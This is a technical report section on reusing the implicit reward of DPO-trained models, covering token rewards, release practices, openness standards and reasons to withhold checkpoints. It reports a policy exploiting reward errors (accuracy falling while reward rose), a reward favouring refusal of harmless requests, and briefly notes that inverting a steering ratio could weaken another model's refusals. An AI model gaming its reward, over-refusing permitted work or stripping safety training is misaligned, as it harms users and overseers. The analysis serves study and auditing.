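According to Chen and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues used this property in *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) by training a DPO model and then using it to supply a reward for every token during PPO training. In such a set-up, the policy being trained generates a response, the DPO model and its reference model both process it, and PPO uses the resulting token scores as rewards.

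If PPO starts from the DPO reference model and uses the same β for its KL penalty, the best possible result is the DPO model the user already has. In the formula for π_target, setting π_strong equal to π_ref and γ equal to 1 cancels the reference model and leaves only π_DPO. Token rewards may make this optimum easier to reach, but they don't change it, since they sum to the whole-response reward.

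Reinforcement learning can produce a model that differs from the DPO model if the starting model, the penalty or the reward changes. For instance, starting from the DPO model with the same β would double the changes that DPO made. In the worked example, the log-ratio of response A would be 16 instead of 8, apart from a constant for the prompt. A user could also add a reward for correct answers, so that training improves correctness without losing the preferences.

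As with the length penalty, a wrong β would give the implicit reward the wrong weight in the sum. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the implicit reward favours a wrong answer by 0.5 at the developer's β of 0.1, setting β to 1 raises that lead to 5, and the wrong answer gets the higher total. A practical solution is to measure how much the implicit reward varies among responses to the same prompt and scale it to have the intended influence. The variation can change as the model learns, so the user should measure it again during training.

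The missing prompt term, β log Z(x), is a smaller problem. Omitting it shifts the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, which doesn't change the expected update to the policy. The shift may add noise if the algorithm has a poor estimate of the average reward for each prompt.

Token rewards, like token-level steering, require the models to have compatible tokens. If the new policy has a different tokeniser, the user can still add up the scores and assign the total to the end of the response, but this loses the token-level detail that made the method attractive. The user might instead be able to assign scores to larger units that all the models can identify, such as sentences.

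### Errors that appear during optimisation

The ranking tests in the previous section use a fixed set of responses, but during training the responses shift towards whatever scores well. Pan and colleagues explain that a policy in reinforcement learning gradually starts producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Training can therefore make a kind of response common even if it almost never appears in the test set, and mistakes in scoring it then become important.

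In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to turn questions about a database into SQL queries. After SFT, they ran DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect queries. After each pass through the data, they sampled new queries from the model and compared the queries' average implicit reward with the share that returned the right result.

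Accuracy rose and then fell, while the average implicit reward kept rising. By the end, the queries were 27% longer than before DPO, and the share that would not run had grown from 2.0% to 19.6%. In one failed query, a wrong token that never appeared in the training data had an exceptionally high score.

The outcome was much better when the training examples included written reasoning before each query. With this reasoning, the average reward levelled off at about the same time as accuracy, and the share of queries that would not run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%. The form of the responses can therefore affect how easily a model exploits errors in the reward, even when the task and the starting model are the same.

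The average implicit reward over the policy's own samples rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference model, whether or not the responses improve. A rising reward is therefore not a warning sign by itself, and a developer can't use the average to decide when to stop training. The useful evidence in this experiment is that accuracy fell while the reward rose.

In the experiment, the policy and its implicit reward changed together, but a recovered reward used in another system normally stays fixed while a new model trains against it. This removes one source of drift, but the reward's errors also stay fixed, so the new model has time to learn to exploit them. A substitute reference adds more errors. For example, if the substitute gives too little probability to a certain phrase, the new model may learn to insert that phrase everywhere.

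The best protection is a second measure of quality that is not used in training. For code or SQL, this could be whether the output runs and gives the right result, and for chat, a sample of human judgements or an explicit reward model trained on other data. If this measure starts to fall while the implicit reward keeps rising, it is time to stop training or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Response length and the share of malformed outputs are also worth tracking, since both changed sharply in the SQL experiment and are easy to measure.

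### What each use requires

The last column of the table distinguishes what researchers have tested from what is inferred here from the formulas and from related results.

| Use | What the user needs | Tolerance for a substitute reference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting preference pairs | Policy, reference, existing pairs | High | Tested on one dataset, with a base model as the reference |
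| Picking the best of several answers | Policy, reference, a model to write answers | Moderate, if a test on labelled pairs gives good results | Inference |
| Labelling new pairs (DICE) | Policy, reference, prompts, preferably some original pairs | Low in the first round; later rounds use the user's own checkpoints | Inference |
| Training a larger model | Small policy and reference, larger model, prompts with responses | Uncertain | A base model worked in a toy task and gave a small gain in chat, where the starting model also differed |
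| Steering a large pretrained model | Small policy and its base model, large model, shared vocabulary or conversion to bytes | The base model is the right reference | Tested, but not for the effect of DPO alone |
| Steering a large model that has had SFT | Small policy and SFT checkpoint, large model, shared vocabulary or conversion to bytes | Low | Inference |
| Token rewards in reinforcement learning | Policy, reference, new policy with the same tokeniser, separate quality measure | Very low | Inference |

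## What developers should release so that the reward can be reused and checked

A developer can prevent most of the problems described so far by publishing the reference model and a page of settings, which are nearly all that someone needs to rank responses with the reward. Someone who wants to repeat the DPO run, or find out which preferences it rewarded, also needs the preference data and a record of the training.

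| Item | Exact scoring | Repeating the DPO run | Auditing the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, with its exact version | Required | Required | Required |
| DPO checkpoint from before any later training | Required | Useful for comparison | Required |
| Chat template, tokeniser, length limit, numerical precision | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss variant | Required | Required | Required |
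| β | Sets the scale, not the ranking | Required | Sets the scale |
| A few scored examples | Needed to verify the script | Useful | Needed to verify the script |
| Preference data | Not needed | Required | Needed to trace a preference to its source |
| Training code, other settings, logs | Not needed | Required | Useful |
| Explicit reward model trained on the same data | Not needed | Not needed | Useful for comparison |
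| Base model | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to measure what SFT changed |

The exact version matters because developers sometimes replace the files in a public repository without changing its name. A hash, which is a short string computed from a file's contents, identifies the version because any change to the file gives a different hash. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that re-ran much of the training of OLMo 2, identifies each of its SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning datasets by name and revision hash. Developers can identify the reference model in the same way.

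If the reference model is already public under another name, the developer only needs to give that name and a hash of the weights. If it is private, nobody can compute the reward from the hash alone, but an auditor who later gets access to the weights can use the hash to confirm that they are the right ones.

The loss variant determines whether users should add or average the log-probabilities and whether the score needs a reference model. A developer who ran several rounds of DPO should list the reference model, β and preference data for each round separately.

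### Scored examples

Even with all the settings, a script can make one of the silent errors described earlier, such as leaving out the end-of-sequence token. A small file of scored examples would help users catch these errors. For each of perhaps 50 responses, it would contain the exact text, the token IDs, and the log-probability of every response token under both models. At 500 tokens per response, the log-probabilities take up about 200 kB. The examples should include cases that scripts often get wrong, such as a conversation with several turns, a system prompt, and a response cut off by the length limit.

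The file also helps users find the cause of an error. If the token IDs differ, the template or tokeniser is wrong. If the policy's log-probabilities match but the reference model's don't, the user has probably loaded the wrong reference model. If the log-probabilities match for every token but the total doesn't, the script is probably including the wrong tokens in the sum. Small differences are normal because hardware and software round numbers differently. The developer could score the file on two kinds of GPU and publish the largest difference as a tolerance.

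### What real releases include

The documentation for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models leaves out the first item in the table. As Lambert and colleagues point out, it describes the models only as "trained with DPO", so outsiders have to guess the reference model.

The small research release by Shamima is much easier to use. It contains the merged SFT checkpoint, the DPO adapter, the value of β, and an explicit reward model trained from the same checkpoint. A file for each run records the number of steps, batch size, learning rate, random seed and duration. The comparison between the two rewards is flawed because DPO ran for 500 steps and the explicit reward model was trained for only 470. TRL's reward trainer drops examples that are too long, while its DPO trainer shortens them. Without the records, a user might attribute the effect of this difference to the type of reward.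 The main omission is a set of scored examples.

Larger developers can publish each stage too. Tülu 3 has a public SFT checkpoint, DPO checkpoint and explicit reward model, which other researchers used in experiments described earlier. For OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the settings and test results for each stage of post-training. The developers of the 32B model tried five learning rates for DPO before choosing 2 × 10⁻⁶. A release should state the settings of the run that produced the published model, because the range of settings tried isn't enough to repeat that run.

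There may also be no explicit reward model to publish. The 32B model's developers no longer needed one for the RLVR stage after they switched to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. If a developer never trains an explicit reward model, the DPO checkpoints and preference data may be the only evidence of which preferences the training rewarded.

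*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* is a practical test of how complete the OLMo 2 release is. The researchers started from a published pretraining checkpoint and ran the remaining stages themselves, running DPO on their final SFT model and RLVR on their final DPO model. Outsiders could therefore repeat these stages, although their models may not have matched the originals.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published the checkpoints, training code, logs and data for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. This recent family still uses DPO, as does Apertus 1.5. The Olmo 3 Think and Instruct models went through DPO, but the RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and so have no DPO reward. Users therefore need the training history of the particular model, not just the family.

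Publishing a checkpoint is also far cheaper than making others recreate it. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3 Think 32B took 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or about $2.75 million at market prices. Post-training took about nine of those days, or roughly $440,000 at the same rate. This includes reinforcement learning and repeated runs with different settings, so retraining only the SFT checkpoint would cost less. The developer already has that checkpoint and can publish it by uploading 64 GB, at two bytes per parameter.

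### What evaluators can learn from the checkpoints

If developers release a checkpoint from every training stage, evaluators can find out which stage produced a behaviour. Suppose a model praises users' business plans too readily. An evaluator writes 200 pairs of replies, one flattering and one candid, and measures how much each stage changed the gap between their log-probabilities. On average, SFT might move the gap 1 unit towards flattery, DPO 6 units, and reinforcement learning half a unit back towards candour. With only the base and final models, the evaluator would see a total shift of 6.5 units but couldn't tell that most of it came from DPO.

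The evaluator should also have each checkpoint answer the same prompts, since a model may never write the replies in the test pairs. If flattery becomes common only after DPO, the evaluator should then look at the preference data. A plausible cause would be that the flattering response is marked as chosen in 70% of the pairs where only one response flatters the user. The evaluator could confirm this by repeating DPO without those pairs and checking whether the flattery disappears. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* uses this kind of design, with a treated model and a control that go through post-training with the same settings.

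Evaluators can also use the implicit reward to check which responses DPO favoured. In RewardBench's safety section, the harmless requests contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. The next table shows how often three DPO models gave the right response the higher reward.

| Model | Dangerous request: refusal is right | Offensive request: refusal is right | Harmless request: answer is right |
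|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 82.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 93.0% | 83.0% | 41.6% |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 25.0% | 61.0% | 92.4% |

Tülu's reward distinguishes fairly well between harmful and harmless requests. Zephyr's mostly favours answering, even when the request is dangerous, while Qwen's favours refusing more than half of the harmless requests. The overall safety score would not show these opposite errors. The Qwen result is less certain because the benchmark may have used the wrong reference model.

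Releasing the preference data helps others explain why two models' rewards differ, which they could not learn from the rewards alone. According to Lambert and colleagues, Zephyr 7B α and β differ only in how the developers filtered the UltraFeedback preference data. The α version scored 74.3% on Safety and 91.6% on Chat, while β scored 61.0% and 95.3%. Lambert and colleagues attribute the safety difference to the removal of refusals from the data.

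#### What the reward can't show

An auditor can't tell from the implicit reward alone what the developer intended. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately adjusted the lengths of responses in the preference data to encourage concise answers. Another developer's data might favour short answers by accident, perhaps because the labellers were in a hurry. Both implicit rewards could favour short answers equally, so an auditor would need the developers' documentation to know which preference was deliberate.

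The reward also doesn't show whose preferences it reflects. When the pairs contrast a strong model's responses with a weak model's, as Olmo 3's do, the reward reflects the differences between the two models, including stylistic habits that nobody chose to reward. Even a clear preference in the scores may be a side effect, since DPO can lower the reward of a good response just because its wording differs from the chosen one.

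An auditor also can't assume that the final product behaves as the DPO reward suggests. Later reinforcement learning may have changed the model, and a company may add a system prompt or a separate safety filter. A reward that favours dangerous answers is a reason to test the product, but it doesn't prove that the product gives such answers.

### What openness standards ask for

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts releases into three classes. The lowest, Class III, requires the final weights and only recommends checkpoints from "key intermediate stages of training". Class II adds the training code, including any code for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Class I requires intermediate checkpoints, log files and datasets, including data used for alignment.

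A Class I release should therefore contain nearly everything in the table at the start of this section. However, the phrase "key intermediate stages" is open to interpretation, so a developer could publish dozens of pretraining checkpoints and decide that the SFT checkpoint isn't a key stage. Developers also classify their own models, and the framework relies on the community to dispute false claims.

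Class I also requires optimiser states, which reward users don't need because they play no part in computing the reward. These states allow someone to resume training exactly where it stopped. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two extra numbers for every weight. At 32-bit precision, these take up four times as much space as the 16-bit weights.

The framework's metadata file could also include a separate field for the DPO reference model and its hash. It already has a field for the model's origin, which White and colleagues describe as generally the foundation model. For a DPO model, that could lead a user to the base model when the SFT checkpoint is the right reference.

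The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes the version proposed at the time as 11 components from the Model Openness Framework plus licensing requirements. Class I requires more components, so a model could meet the proposed definition without being a Class I release. Anyone who needs the reference model should look for the checkpoint itself rather than rely on the "open source" label.

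*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on what they disclose, using 100 indicators. Some cover whether a developer discloses every training stage, the objective of each stage, and the models from which the final model derives. Others cover access to the training code, data and weights. None of the indicator names mentions intermediate checkpoints.

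Those indicators would still help someone trying to identify a reference model. But a company could earn the points by describing every stage in detail without publishing the SFT checkpoint. Writer, for example, scored 72 out of 100 without releasing the weights of its main model. Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek only 32 points and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, 26, although both publish model weights. Computing the DPO reward requires both the weights and information about how the developer trained them.

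### Reasons to keep checkpoints private

#### Storage and support

Publishing the SFT and DPO checkpoints alongside the final model triples the storage for weights, from 16 GB to 48 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training data takes up far more space. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) puts OLMo 2's uncompressed pretraining data at 22.4 TB, about 350 times the size of a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint. Storage is therefore a weak objection to publishing a single reference model, though it is a reasonable objection to publishing everything.

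The work of supporting a released SFT checkpoint is harder to estimate. Users may mistake the checkpoint for the finished model and report its errors as bugs. A clear name and a notice that the checkpoint is for research would prevent some of this, and the developer doesn't have to promise updates.

#### Commercial value

Good preference data is expensive, and releasing a DPO model together with its reference model gives others some of that data's value. As described earlier, researchers trained a larger model using a pair of small ones and got better results than by running DPO on the larger model directly. A competitor could do the same without buying any preference data. The SFT checkpoint could also be a better starting point for the competitor's own training than the finished model.

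However, openness can benefit companies commercially. Wan and colleagues found that the three highest-scoring companies in their index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks. This doesn't show that publishing an SFT checkpoint would bring in customers.

#### Data licences

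A developer may not have the right to publish its preference data, which could include private conversations or licensed text. White and colleagues also note that some companies forbid using their models' outputs to train other models. These can be good reasons to keep the data private, but exact scoring needs only the checkpoints. The developer can publish those and describe the data in general terms, unless its licences also restrict models trained on the data.

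Checkpoints can also reveal some of the text used to train them. *Extracting alignment data in open models* tests for this by giving OLMo 2 only the opening of its chat template and comparing its output with the 939,000 examples in its public SFT dataset. A developer with private data should run a similar test on the SFT checkpoint before publishing it. Because the final model went through the same SFT, the test should measure how much more the SFT checkpoint reveals than the final model does.

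#### Less safety training

An SFT checkpoint may follow instructions well but lack the refusals that the final model learned from DPO. That could make it more useful than the base model to someone who wants harmful help. Someone with both the checkpoint and the final model could also invert the ratio in the steering formula to move another model away from the preferred responses. If the preference data taught refusals, this could weaken the other model's refusals.

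How much risk releasing the SFT checkpoint adds depends on the model and on what is already public. A developer can measure part of this risk by giving the SFT and final models the same harmful requests. If the SFT model refuses 94% of them and the final model refuses 96%, the checkpoint adds little risk of this kind. If the SFT model instead refuses 30%, and is capable enough to cause serious harm, keeping the checkpoint private is much easier to justify. If the base model is also private, the SFT checkpoint might be the first public version without the later safety training.

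### Partial remedies

A developer who trained a model with DPO using LoRA can publish the adapter separately. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-64 adapter has about 3% as many parameters as the matrix. This saves storage but doesn't keep the reference model private, because anyone who also has the merged DPO model can subtract the adapter from it and recover the reference weights, apart from rounding errors.

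The developer could instead train an explicit reward model to reproduce the implicit reward and publish only that. If it is trained to match the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, it doesn't have to learn the arbitrary baseline for each prompt. Users would need only this model, which could be small, and not the SFT checkpoint. It might also rank paraphrased responses more accurately than the implicit reward does, since explicit reward models tend to depend less on exact wording. That would be a drawback for an audit, though, because the auditor wants to know what DPO rewarded, including its mistakes.

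The developer should report how often the distilled model and the implicit reward agree for each kind of prompt. If medical questions make up 1% of the test pairs, the distilled model could disagree with the implicit reward on every one of them and still agree on 99% of all pairs.

A third option is to host a scoring service that takes a prompt and a response and returns the log-ratio. If the DPO policy is public, the service only needs to return the response's log-probability under the reference model, and users can compute the policy's log-probability themselves. This gives the exact reward without publishing the reference weights, but the developer has to pay for the service and keep it running. Competitors could also collect scores and train their own reward model on them, although rate limits would slow them down.

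Scores from a hosted service are hard to check independently. Lambert and colleagues put the scores of private companies' reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard but left them out of the paper because others couldn't reproduce them. The developer can reduce this problem by publishing the hash of the reference model, keeping old versions available, and letting a trusted outside group check that the service runs the right weights.

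| Reason for withholding | Separate adapter | Distilled reward model | Hosted scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and support | Saves storage | Adds one model, which can be small | Adds running costs |
| Commercial value | Doesn't help | Keeps the checkpoint private but passes on some of the preferences | Keeps the checkpoint private, but competitors can collect scores |
| Data licences | Avoids publishing the data | Avoids publishing the data | Avoids publishing the data |
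| Less safety training | Doesn't help | Keeps the checkpoint private | Keeps the checkpoint private |
| Gives the exact implicit reward | Yes, with the reference model | No | Yes, if it runs the right model |

If none of these is practical but the preference data is public, the developer can still publish the reference model's log-probability for each response in it. For OLMo 2's DPO dataset, which has 378,000 examples with two responses each, these log-probabilities would take up about 3 MB. Anyone with the DPO checkpoint could then compute the exact reward for every response in the dataset and see which preferences the model had learned, but they couldn't score new responses.
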